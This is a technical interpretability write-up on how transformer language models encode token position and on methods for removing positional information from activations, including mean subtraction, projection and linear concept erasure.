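$$\Delta R^2_{\text{unchanged}} = \Delta R^2_{\text{mask}} + \Delta R^2_{\text{stream}}, \qquad \Delta R^2_{\text{stream}} = \Delta R^2_{\text{no mask}}$$

Ruscio and colleagues call this an approximation because removing the mask also changes the activations in the stream. As the uniform head shows, the mask in one layer can add positional information to the stream for the next. Removing the mask everywhere also removes that information, so the calculation attributes part of the stream's contribution to the mask.

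They check this indirectly. If the two ways of disabling RoPE reveal the same positional information, both should raise the effect by the same factor. The factors agree well for Mistral (2.14 and 2.12) and Llama (2.88 and 2.71), but less well for Qwen (3.24 and 2.42). A more direct test would take the stream from an ordinary run and remove the mask in one layer at a time, which would change the denominator but not the scores.

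The estimated share of the mask also depends heavily on how one averages:

| Model | One regression per head | First five query positions | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 88% | 49% | 34% |

Query position accounts for some of this. The effect is concentrated at the start of the text, where one more term changes the denominator most. The average $\Delta R^2$ was between 0.25 and 0.31 over the first five query positions, and about a quarter of that over the next seven. In Llama and Mistral, the effect at positions 5 to 11 was slightly larger without the mask than with it, which would make the mask's share negative. The difference is within the margin of error, but the split has little meaning at these positions.

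The last column probably gives early positions extra weight. The measurements by query position fall into seven ranges, and averaging these ranges equally gives the stream a share of 61 per cent in Llama, 20 per cent in Qwen and 65 per cent in Mistral, close to the layer averages of 62, 21 and 66 per cent. If the layer averages do weight the ranges equally, the first five positions together count for as much as the last 56.

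The mask's share also varied with model size, from 82 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B to 64 per cent in both the 3B and 8B models, while the total effect stayed about the same. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to architecture. They suggest that Qwen's modified rotation speeds suppress the stream's contribution, and that Mistral's limited attention window lets that contribution build up with depth, from about half of the effect in the first layer to about 90 per cent by layer 25. Three families are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in training data and in their use of a BOS token. Mistral also looks almost the same as Qwen when one regression is fitted per head.

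### The first token as a source

Some of the stream's contribution comes from position 0, where the vector depends only on the token there. In Llama-3.2-3B without the mask, $\Delta R^2$ over the first five query positions was 0.115. Replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's embedding before the run lowered it by about 40 per cent, to 0.068. Replacing the vector at position 0 in layer 11 with an average vector from the middle of the same text lowered it to 0.089.

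Making that second replacement in every layer instead raised the value to 0.147. The vector at position 0 is normally the same for every text, but the replacement made it different for each one, and Ruscio and colleagues attribute the increase to this variation. They do not identify the source of the other 60 per cent, and the 40 per cent figure applies only to the earliest queries of one model with its mask removed.

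Another test moved the BOS token to position 8. In Llama-3.2-1B, one head then gave position 8 an average of 92 per cent of the attention from later tokens, and in Mistral the figure was 94 per cent. The sink moved only partly, since a head in Llama still gave position 0 an average of 59 per cent.

Ruscio and colleagues then tried to remove the effect from Llama-3.2-1B. They fitted the direction in the stream that best predicts position and projected it out, which lowered the average $\Delta R^2$ by 3 per cent. Zeroing the outputs of the 52 heads that attend most to the sink lowered it by 8 per cent, while zeroing those of 52 random heads lowered it by 17 per cent. The effect is therefore not concentrated in the heads that attend most to the sink.

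The stream contributes only an estimated 18 per cent of the effect in this model, and no projection of the stream can change the number of terms in a denominator. Projecting out one direction removed 3 per cent of the effect, or about a sixth of the stream's contribution. This result rules out a single direction as the only carrier, but not a positional subspace of several dimensions.

### Previous-token heads in GPT-2

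GPT-2 adds position vectors to its residual stream at the start, but it also relies on positional information that its heads recover. Averaging the rows of $W_{pos}$ in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, leaves the output of GPT-2 small almost unchanged. Performance begins to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. Head 11 in layer 4 attends almost entirely to the previous token, and its attention pattern is nearly the same after the averaging, even though the position vectors no longer distinguish the previous token from its neighbours.

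The missing detail comes from attention in earlier layers. Preventing every fifth token from attending to the previous token in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the pattern of head 11, even with $W_{pos}$ intact. Some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to earlier tokens, and their outputs vary with position as the uniform case predicts.

Head 2 in layer 2 shows how a model can use such a signal. Near the current token, its scores increase with position. Since the mask excludes later tokens, this alone would favour the current token. But the head also gives a low score to any token that matches the current one, so the previous token scores highest. This works less well when a word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then gets a low score too. Head 11 in layer 4 appears to combine the results of at least six such heads.

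One can estimate the positional part of a later layer by running the model on a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector. At layer 2 this part again forms a helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the helix of $W_{pos}$, with angles of 8 to 10 degrees between the two spaces, but the curve is different. Subtracting the rows of $W_{pos}$ at this layer would therefore remove the wrong vectors.

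Averaging this later helix in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages the attention pattern of the head in that layer. The same averaging just before layer 4 hardly affects head 11, so by then the model has stored the identity of the previous token in some other form. This evidence comes from attention plots for individual prompts, not from averages over a large body of text.

### The position signal in the indirect-object circuit

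Models can also keep track of another token's position. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. At the second "John", some heads detect the repetition. Four other heads, called S-inhibition heads, carry the result to the end of the sentence. A final group of heads then copies a name from the first clause, avoiding the repeated one.

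The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the name to avoid and the place where it first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Using different names in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the name signal uninformative. Swapping the two names in the first clause reverses the position signal but keeps the name signal. The table gives the average logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers the right name.

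| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these values with an average error of 7 per cent of the original difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

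The signal does not encode absolute positions. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, when the outputs came from sentences with a longer opening, which moves both names further from the start. Wang and colleagues expect that the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". But the longer opening did not change that distance, so the test cannot distinguish a distance signal from one that means "the first name" or "the second name".

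Nanda favours the second reading in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*. He credits Variengien with observing that the signal still works when moved between sentence templates that have the names at different positions. This would count against distance only if the distances also differed between the templates.

The position signal comes from the heads that detect the repetition, some of which are induction heads. Altering the positional information in their outputs had at least 88 per cent of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names had less than 8 per cent. The keys of these induction heads depend on two previous-token heads, the same ones in layers 2 and 4 that survived the averaging of $W_{pos}$. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect through the queries. GPT-2 small therefore seems to use the previous-token algorithm for induction in these sentences,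 rather than the pointer algorithm.

The output of the induction heads points to an earlier name, and subtracting the current token's own position would not remove this pointer.

### Counting in words

A word can have one token or several, so a head cannot reliably find the previous word by going back a fixed number of tokens. Nanda therefore tested whether GPT-2 small represents which word of a sentence a token belongs to.

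He gave the model a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random English words, each one to three tokens long. He trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 3 to predict, from each word's last token, whether the word was first, second and so on. The training and test prompts used different words. Among tokens at the same absolute position, the probe's guesses clustered around the correct word number. The separation was clear for the first few words and much weaker for later ones. He did not record an overall accuracy.

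Nanda calls the work rough and lists several weaknesses. Later words tend to have later positions, and he did not balance the data, so the probe could partly rely on absolute position. It could also use whether a word's last token starts with a space. If it does, the word has only one token, which makes a higher word number more likely at a given position. He also did not test whether the model uses the directions that the probe found.

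His guess at the mechanism is a variant of the uniform head. Suppose a head gives a score of 3 to the line break before the sentence, a score of 1 to each token that begins with a space, and ignores everything else. After $n$ words, the share of attention on those tokens is

$$\frac{n\,e^{1}}{e^{3} + n\,e^{1}}$$

This is 0.12 after one word and 0.21 after two, but 0.73 after twenty and 0.74 after twenty-one. If the head writes a fixed direction for tokens that begin with a space, the strength of that direction gives the word count, and an MLP can turn it into a separate direction for each number. Such a head would count well only near the start of a sentence, which fits the probe's errors. This also suggests a model would represent a word's position as "third word of the fifth sentence" rather than "ninety-eighth word".

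Averaging activations by token position would blur a code for word number, because the same word number falls at different token positions in different texts. To test for such a code, an analyst would need to compare, for example, third and fourth words that end at the same token position and have the same number of tokens. The analyst would then need to check whether removing the probe's directions changes how any head attends to the previous word.

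## Removing position by subtracting averages

Averaging the residual-stream vectors at one position over thousands of unrelated texts leaves little information about any one text. If the averages at positions 200 and 700 differ, the cause is position or something that varies with position. An analyst can therefore estimate the positional part of the stream at any layer and subtract it without knowing how the model produced it. The method needs no position matrix, so it also works for rotary models and for models with no position encoding.

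### The decomposition

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the vector of the token at position $t$ in text $c$ as a sum of four terms:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

For $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the first three terms at a given layer are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

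The vector $\mu$ is the overall average. The positional mean $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average of text $c$ minus $\mu$. The remainder, $\text{resid}_{c,t}$, contains most of what identifies the current word, since averaging over a text mixes its words together. Song and Zhong call the remainder "not negligible" but do not study it closely.

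To apply the method, the analyst runs the model on many texts of equal length and averages the vectors separately for each layer and position. Subtracting the layer's overall average from these gives the positional means, and the cleaned vector is

$$\tilde h_{c,t} = h_{c,t} - \text{pos}_t$$

The text average and the remainder stay in, as does $\mu$. Removing $\mu$ as well is a separate decision, which mainly affects cosines.

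The arithmetic is the same as in a two-way analysis of variance, a standard way to split measurements into the effects of two factors. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) had already used a similar split, but it took an average for each time step and each input word, rather than each time step and each text. It notes that the averages would capture the two effects exactly if the network updated its vectors linearly, which it does not.

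### One coordinate by hand

Two three-token texts show how the subtraction works and how it can go wrong. The numbers are the values of a single coordinate.

| | Regular case | B's last value raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Text B | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Average at each position | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 7.5 |
| Overall average $\mu$ | 4 | 4.5 |
| Positional means | −2, 0, 2 | −2.5, −0.5, 3 |
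| Text averages minus $\mu$ (A, B) | −1, 1 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Text A after subtraction | 3, 3, 3 | 3.5, 3.5, 2 |
| Text B after subtraction | 5, 5, 5 | 5.5, 5.5, 7 |
| Remainder for A | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Remainder for B | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |

In the regular case, both texts rise by 2 at each step, so the decomposition is exact and subtracting the positional means makes each text constant. In the other case, text A is the same, but text B's last value is 3 too high for the regular pattern. After subtraction, A's first two values are 3.5 and its last is 2. An analyst might look for something special about A's last word, although the cause is in text B. Subtraction also halves the irregularity in B, whose last value now exceeds its other two by only 1.5.

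If the odd value happens to occur in only one text, averaging over more texts will dilute it. A change of 3 in one text out of 6,400 moves the average at that position by less than 0.0005. The analyst can also estimate the means on one set of texts and subtract them from another, so that no text influences its own correction. Neither remedy helps if half of all texts behave like B, because the positional mean is then wrong for both kinds of text, however many the analyst averages.

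### The size and shape of the positional means

In 2023, Song and Zhong released measurements of GPT-2 small, BERT, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model that uses ALiBi. They computed the averages from 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens. These sequences cover only half of GPT-2's 1,024 positions, or about one turn of its helix.

On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, GPT-2's positional means had an estimated rank of 11.4, averaged over layers, which means that about 11 directions stood out from noise. The means traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, in every layer except the last few. The strength of the positional means, which Song and Zhong call relative norm, was 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2. It is a ratio of operator norms:

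$$\text{relative norm} = \frac{\lVert P\rVert_{\text{op}}}{\lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}}$$

The columns of $M$ are the vectors $h_{c,t} - \mu$, and the columns of $P$ are the matching positional means. The operator norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a unit vector. The ratio therefore compares the positional means with the whole stream, each along its own strongest direction, and ignores all other directions.

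The relative norm compares the spread of the positional means along their strongest direction with the spread of the stream along its own, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that position accounts for 84 per cent of the variance. Suppose position moves the vectors along one direction with a variance of 9, and content moves them along 100 other directions with a variance of 1 in each. The relative norm is 1 because the strongest direction is purely positional, but position accounts for only 9/109, or 8 per cent, of the variance. Similarly, GPT-2's first residual stream has a relative norm of 1.000 even though its token vectors spread over most of the 768 dimensions. For Llama 2, squaring the relative norm of 0.14 gives 0.02, so the positional means have about 2 per cent as much variance along their strongest direction as the stream has along its own.

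The relative norm depends on the layer and, in GPT-2, on the kind of text:

| Layer | GPT-2, web pages | GPT-2, code from GitHub | Llama 2, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.812 | 0.147 |
| 8 | 0.974 | 0.489 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.386 | 0.154 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.303 | 0.154 |
| 12 | 0.075 | 0.123 | 0.148 |

Song and Zhong list the final layer among the artefacts they removed, because it has little positional structure. But their values for GPT-2 average 0.84 only if the final layer, layer 12, is included, and 0.90 without it.

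The method also excludes the first token, because the attention it attracts distorts the results. The stable rank of GPT-2's positional means, which is their total squared length divided by the part along their strongest direction, was about 1.9 in most layers. This is consistent with the exclusion, since a huge vector at position 0 would have pushed the stable rank close to 1. An analyst who copies the method therefore has no reliable positional mean for position 0 and should treat that position separately.

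In Llama 2, the stable rank was almost exactly 1 in most layers, even without the first token, so nearly all the variation in the positional means lies along a single direction. Massive activations are a likely cause, because Sun and colleagues found them in this model at the first full stop or line break as well as at the starting token, and the first full stop usually comes early in a text.

The positional means overlap little with the text averages. In GPT-2, their cosine similarity was 0.051 on web pages, below the roughly 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors. In Llama 2, it was 0.190 on web pages and 0.316 on Wikipedia text. The paper calls this figure an average in one place and a maximum in another, so the comparison with chance is uncertain.

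The curve keeps a similar shape when the text changes. On code, GPT-2's positional means had an estimated rank of 11.5 and remained smooth. BLOOM's still formed a spiral on sequences of random tokens, which suggests that the curve comes from the model and not from the structure of documents. Song and Zhong ran the random-token test only on BLOOM. They also compared the shapes of the curves, not the vectors themselves, so their results aren't enough to show that means measured on web pages are the right ones to subtract from code.

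### Context windows

The most extensive use of the decomposition so far is in work on why models fail on texts longer than those in training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, continued training six versions of a small model, TinyLlama, with different position schemes and attention spans, all with a context window of 2,048 tokens. They then averaged vectors over 32,000 samples of the training text. They use "positional vector" to mean the whole average at a position, including $\mu$.

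One experiment removed parts of the value vectors inside attention, either at the first few tokens or at later tokens up to the 256th. Dong and colleagues repeated it on three larger rotary models. The table gives perplexities.

| Model | Unchanged | First few tokens, whole average removed | First few tokens, positional mean removed | Later tokens, positional mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no position encoding | 7.56 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 10.23 |
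| TinyLlama, RoPE | 6.06 | 12.28 | over 1,000 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 17.20 | over 1,000 | 6.60 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 37.92 | over 1,000 | 6.52 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217 | 7.98 |

In the rotary models, removing only the positional mean did far more damage than removing the whole average. Attention sinks may explain this. If the first token's value vectors are close to zero, as they are in GPT-2, the positional mean there is roughly $-\mu$, and subtracting it adds $\mu$. Heads that write almost nothing by attending to the first token would then write the average value vector. Subtracting the positional mean at later tokens hardly affected the rotary models.

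Dong and colleagues conclude that later tokens get their positional information from the first few tokens, which act as anchors. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional means. By layer 7, the means differed across the whole text. Removing the content part of the values at the first few tokens did little harm in TinyLlama, but it raised perplexity to 17.6 in Llama-3-8B and 42.3 in Yi-9B, so the larger models also use content from these tokens.

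For texts of 8,192 tokens, Dong and colleagues found that perplexity stayed stable only in the two versions whose positional means beyond token 2,048 still resembled those within the window. In the others, including the ALiBi version, the means changed rapidly after that point. To test whether this causes the failure, they edited the averages in the version without position encodings. At layer 4, from the fifth token on, they replaced the average vector $p_t$ with a stretched one:

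$$\hat h_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha\,\hat p_t$$

Here $\hat p_t$ comes from stretching the averages for 2,048 positions over a longer range, and $\alpha$ is a factor slightly above 1. On books of 4,096 tokens, the edit lowered perplexity from over 1,000 to 15.6. At 2,048 tokens, it raised perplexity from 11.9 to 13.5. At 8,192 tokens, with other settings, it lowered perplexity only to 73.8, while an existing method that rescales attention scores reached 46.6. Dong and colleagues chose the settings partly by the perplexity they produced. The recovery at 4,096 tokens is still strong evidence that the measured averages contain positional information that the model uses.

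### Image models

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applied Song and Zhong's approach to two image models, using square image patches in place of tokens and 5,000 images in place of texts. One model was trained on labelled images and the other, DINOv2, on unlabelled ones.

DINOv2's activations looked similar from layer to layer, but much less so after the positional means were subtracted. Much of the apparent stability was therefore a positional pattern that persisted through the network while the content changed. Subtraction made little difference in the model trained on labels.

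The paper checked the subtraction with linear probes. Before subtraction, the probes could predict a patch's location almost perfectly in the early layers and with about 20 per cent accuracy in the deepest ones. Afterwards, they performed at chance in every layer. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because once every position has the same average vector, a linear probe trained in the usual way on those data can do no better than a constant guess. The result confirms that the averages were accurate enough for the probe's data, but a nonlinear probe might still have found position.

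### Positional information that averages miss

Dong and colleagues give a case in which position leaves no trace in the average. Suppose a head attends uniformly, and value vectors have the same average $\bar v$ at every position. The average output at position $i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} v_{c,j} = \bar v$$

which is the same everywhere. They use this to argue that uneven attention is what creates distinct positional means. But the variance of this output still falls as $i$ grows, as Chi and colleagues showed, so the stream does contain positional information. Its positional means are simply zero, and subtracting them removes nothing.

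The similarity that Zuo and colleagues measured between neighbouring tokens also survives subtraction, because it comes from the words of the particular text rather than from what all texts share. An analyst who clusters the cleaned vectors may therefore still find groups of neighbouring tokens. Subtraction does remove the signal that uniform attention picks up from a BOS token, because the positional means include that signal.

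### Whether position and content add up

The subtraction assumes that being at position $t$ shifts every vector in a layer by the same amount, whatever the text. This is true by construction in GPT-2's first residual stream, but only approximately true after the first nonlinear step.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* gives some idea of the size of the error. It ran the first layer's MLP on token vectors with and without the position vector and took the difference as the positional signal after the MLP. It then compared this signal with a fixed vector for each position, $W_{pos}[i] + \text{MLP}(W_{pos}[i])$. The median cosine was at least 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0. At a cosine of 0.82, subtracting the best multiple of the fixed vector would still leave a remainder 57 per cent as long as the signal. An average over real tokens should fit better than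 this fixed vector, but it cannot fit every token if the signal varies between them.

The assumption can fail badly when there are massive activations. Suppose one entry reaches 2,000 at the first full stop of each text and is near zero elsewhere, and that 1 per cent of texts have their first full stop at position 12. In texts of 512 tokens, the entry's overall average is about 4 and its average at position 12 is 20, so the positional mean is 16. Subtracting this mean at position 12 only reduces the outlier to 1,984 in the texts that have the full stop there, and it adds an error of −16 to the other 99 per cent. Leaving such tokens out of the averages, or using medians, avoids this.

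An analyst can measure the interaction between position and content by sorting tokens by word as well as by position. Let $\bar h_{w,t}$ be the average vector of word $w$ at position $t$, and let $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_t$ be the averages for the word and for the position. With equal numbers of examples for each combination, the interaction is

$$I_{w,t} = \bar h_{w,t} - \bar h_w - \bar h_t + \mu$$

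If the effects of position and word are additive, $I_{w,t}$ is zero apart from sampling error. That error is larger than for positional means because each combination of word and position has fewer examples, so the analyst should check whether any pattern in $I_{w,t}$ recurs in a separate set of texts.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) reports a similar measurement for words and their grammatical classes, such as "run" as a noun or a verb. The word accounted for 19 to 38 per cent of the variation in a token's vector, the class for 1 to 3 per cent and the interaction between them for 2 to 8 per cent. The remaining 56 to 72 per cent was specific to the context. These figures are not about position, but they show that an interaction can account for only a few per cent of total variance and still exceed the effect that the analyst wants to isolate. The interaction of position and content should therefore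 be compared with the positional effect rather than with the whole stream.

The same paper first divided each dimension by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions with very large means and variances would otherwise dominate. Rescaling does not affect the subtraction, which treats each coordinate separately, but it changes ranks, norms and cosines.

The content of the vectors also changes with position, because the model has read more of the text at later positions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studied models that must infer a task from the preceding tokens, and used an analysis of variance to test whether the effects of task and current token are additive. Together, the two effects explained most of the variation in the vectors at late positions, but less at early ones, where the model had not yet inferred the task. A positional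 mean averages over texts regardless of whether the model has inferred the task by that position, so subtracting it can't correct for how much the model has inferred from a particular text.

### How many texts

With $C$ texts, the error in each coordinate of a positional mean is about $\sigma/\sqrt{C}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that coordinate across texts. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many texts. If vectors at a given position typically differ from their mean by a length of 100, the error in the mean has a length of about 10 with 100 texts, 1.25 with Song and Zhong's 6,400 and 0.56 with Dong and colleagues' 32,000. A sample of 100 texts may be enough for GPT-2's early layers, where the positional means are large. In a rotary model, where the means are small, subtracting means estimated from 100 texts could add more noise than it removes.

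Song and Zhong's layer 0 results can be used to check for sampling noise. BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors, so their positional means at layer 0 should be zero if every position has the same mix of words. The relative norm there was 0.012 to 0.013 in BLOOM. If one direction dominates the stream, sampling error alone would give $1/\sqrt{6400} = 0.0125$. In Llama 2 it was 0.029 to 0.038, which noise spread over many directions could explain. Llama 2's later layers, at about 0.15 on web pages, are well above this noise level. On Wikipedia text, most of the layers listed are between 0.06 and 0.08, much closer to it.

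The rank estimates fail the same check. At layer 0, where the true rank should be zero, they were 6 to 8 in both models. The estimates of 8 to 11 in later layers are therefore weak evidence that these models have a positional subspace of about that size. This objection does not apply to GPT-2, which has real position vectors at layer 0.

An analyst can estimate the noise by splitting the texts into two halves and computing the positional means in each. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the dot product of the two estimates for a position is, on average, the squared length of the true positional mean. If the dot product is near zero, there is nothing reliable to subtract. Positional means change slowly after the first few positions, so averaging each with its neighbours can also reduce the noise.

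The texts should come from many documents. In GPT-2, the text averages of passages from the same document had a cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents. A thousand passages from ten books therefore contain much less independent information than a thousand from separate documents.

### Position and document structure

Averaging over more texts does not help if position is correlated with content in all of them. Suppose every text starts at the beginning of a document, 30 per cent have a headline there, and some coordinate is 10 on headline words and 0 on others. The average over the opening positions is 3. If we ignore the overall average, subtracting 3 lowers the coordinate from 10 to 7 on headline words and from 0 to −3 on other opening words. This removes part of a real feature and creates a false contrast between ordinary openings and the rest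 of the text.

Cutting the texts at random points solves this, because every position then has the same mix of headlines, greetings and closing lines, and the averages differ only because of how the model handles position. Song and Zhong describe sampling sequences of 512 tokens from each collection but don't say where in a document the sequences begin. Random cuts work poorly with a prepended BOS token in GPT-2, because a passage that begins mid-sentence after the end-of-document marker is unlike most of the model's training text.

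One of Song and Zhong's experiments may show this confounding. They trained a small transformer on sums written as "a+b=c", with numbers of 5 to 10 digits. Its positional means were jagged, and low frequencies explained only about half of the pattern of similarities between them, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-2. Song and Zhong attribute this to training on data other than language. But the first five characters of every sum are digits, and the plus sign always falls somewhere from the sixth to the eleventh character. The average vectors at those positions must therefore include some of the model's representation of plus signs, even if the model represents position smoothly.

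Random tokens completely break the link between position and document structure, as does the single repeated word mentioned earlier, but both kinds of input are rare in training. Means from randomly cut natural text are safer to subtract, and means from random tokens can serve as a check. If the two sets of means differ greatly, at least part of the apparent position effect depends on the text.

A token at position 500 always has 500 tokens before it, so cutting the text differently cannot separate position from the amount of preceding context. In GPT-2, an analyst can separate them by changing the position numbers assigned to the tokens. If the analyst runs the same 128-token passages with the numbers 0 to 127 and then 500 to 627, the context stays fixed, so any change in the averages comes from the position vectors. This test does not work on a rotary model, because raising all position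 numbers equally leaves every attention score unchanged.

### Position vectors or measured means

For GPT-2 at layer 0, the analyst can subtract the rows of $W_{pos}$, minus their average, exactly and without any text. Computing the means from text is still a good test of the sample, because any departure from the known rows is either sampling error or document structure.

The same vectors are wrong for later layers. Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on a sequence of random tokens and found that the average vector was 10.9 times as long after the first layer as before it, and nearly at right angles to its earlier direction. The positional part also changes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* swapped the positional signals of the first two tokens at the output of the first layer's MLP. Swapping the raw rows of $W_{pos}$ barely changed the attention that later tokens gave to the first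 token, from 0.563 to 0.557, but swapping the rows as rewritten by the MLP reduced it to 0.035. Subtracting $W_{pos}$ from the stream at that point would therefore leave in place the signal that produces the sink.

The test covers only the sink at position 0, which is the least typical position in the model. The original rows are also wrong at other positions, because the positional curve has changed by layer 2. Measured means include whatever the heads and MLPs have written up to that layer, but they have sampling error and may be confounded.

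Subtracting $W_{pos}$ at layer 0 before running the rest of the model is a different experiment, because every later layer then computes its output without the position vectors. The resulting activations come from a damaged model. In the study of sinks, removing all position vectors cut attention to the first token to 17.5 per cent of its normal level. Removing the vectors at layer 0 is a reasonable way to find out what the model needs position for. To study the content that the intact model represents at layer 6, the analyst should run the model unchanged, record the stream at layer 6 and subtract the means measured there.

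## Removing position by projection

Projection removes whole directions from the residual stream, along with all the information in them, whereas subtracting a positional mean shifts every vector at that position by the same amount.

### The operation

Let the positional means at one layer be the columns of a matrix $P$. A singular value decomposition of $P$ gives a set of directions at right angles, ordered by how much the positional means vary along each. With the first $K$ directions as the columns of $V$, the projection is

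$$\tilde h = (I - VV^{\top})\,h$$

The product $V^{\top}h$ gives the component of $h$ along each of the $K$ directions. Multiplying by $V$ turns these $K$ numbers back into a vector in the stream, which the formula subtracts from $h$. This also removes the part of the overall average $\mu$ that lies in those directions. If later layers depend on that part, the analyst can use $h - VV^{\top}(h-\mu)$ instead.

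In the toy case, "bank" has the vector $(2, 1, 2)$ at position 10 and $(2, 1, -2)$ at position 600. Projecting out the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ gives $(2, 1, 0)$ for both. Subtraction would give the same result, but it requires the position of each vector, while projection applies the same matrix to every token.

Projection can also remove positional information that subtraction leaves behind, such as an earlier token's position copied by an attention head, if the copy lies in the same $K$ directions. If the head writes the copy in other directions, neither method removes it.

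### The cost to content

Suppose that a model encodes position along the direction $(1, 0)$ and a feature along the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting out the position direction turns the feature's direction into $(0, 0.8)$, which reduces its squared length from 1 to 0.64. If the feature has an activation of 10, its dot product with the original direction falls from 10 to 6.4, even at tokens where the positional component was zero.

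An analyst who knows about the projection can correct for this by reading along $(0, 1.25)$, which gives 10 again. The correction fails if another feature has the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The two directions have a cosine of 0.28, which subtraction would leave unchanged, but projection turns both into $(0, 0.8)$, so the features can't be distinguished from the projected vector.

For any feature direction $d$ of length 1, the share of squared length lost is

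$$\lVert V^{\top} d\rVert^2$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, projecting out $K$ dimensions removes on average $K/768$ of a random direction's squared norm, or 1.4 per cent for $K = 11$ and 3.9 per cent for $K = 30$. Real features are not random directions, so it is better to compute the loss for each feature of interest.

### How many directions to remove

The estimated rank of the positional means, about 11 in GPT-2, is a reasonable first guess for $K$. Song and Zhong also plotted the singular values, which drop sharply after the first few. They prove that this drop follows if the cosines between positional means change smoothly with position, because a few low-frequency waves then approximate the whole pattern. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies explained 95.4 per cent of the pattern of dot products between positional means, and the ten lowest, which need at most ten directions,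 explained 99.7 per cent.

Removing a high share of the variance is not a safe stopping rule, because position may still be recoverable from the rest. A linear probe can scale up whatever remains, so it may still locate a token precisely from 1 per cent of the variance if that remainder contains little noise.

Sampling noise limits $K$, because only directions that recur in both halves of a split sample are worth removing. The rest mostly reflect which texts were in the sample, and deleting them removes content for no benefit. Within that limit, the analyst can raise $K$ until position is no longer detectable with a probe on new texts. The positional means should again exclude position 0.

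### What near-orthogonality guarantees

Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's positional means are nearly orthogonal to its text averages. This suggests that projecting out position removes little information about a text's topic. The finding is weaker evidence that projection preserves information about individual words, which the text averages mostly leave out. The average cosine can also be low even if a few features overlap heavily with the positional means.

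The cosines measure overlap with the positional means, which lie mostly along the strongest of the $K$ directions, but projection removes all $K$ directions completely. A text average that lay entirely along the eleventh direction would have a cosine near zero with almost every positional mean, and projection would still delete all of it. The better measure for a content vector $c$ is $\lVert V^{\top}c\rVert^2 / \lVert c\rVert^2$, the share of its squared length inside the subspace.

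Even in GPT-2 small, the top 30 directions of $W_{pos}$ overlap slightly with a few of the directions that $W_E$ uses most.

### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines a set of vectors as "linearly guarding" a concept if no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy. It proves that this holds if and only if every class has the same average vector.

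Half of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that replacing a predictor's outputs within a class with their average cannot increase the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its output for the class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the averaged predictor gives the same output for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

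When the classes are positions, the condition is that every positional mean is zero. Subtracting the positional means meets this condition exactly on the texts used to compute them. Belrose and colleagues also show that when each vector's class is known, the smallest edit that meets the condition is to regress the vectors on the class and keep the residual. For positions, the regression predicts the positional mean, so the smallest edit is $h - \text{pos}_t$. An analyst with recorded activations always knows each token's position, so subtraction is the least destructive way to prevent linear prediction of position.

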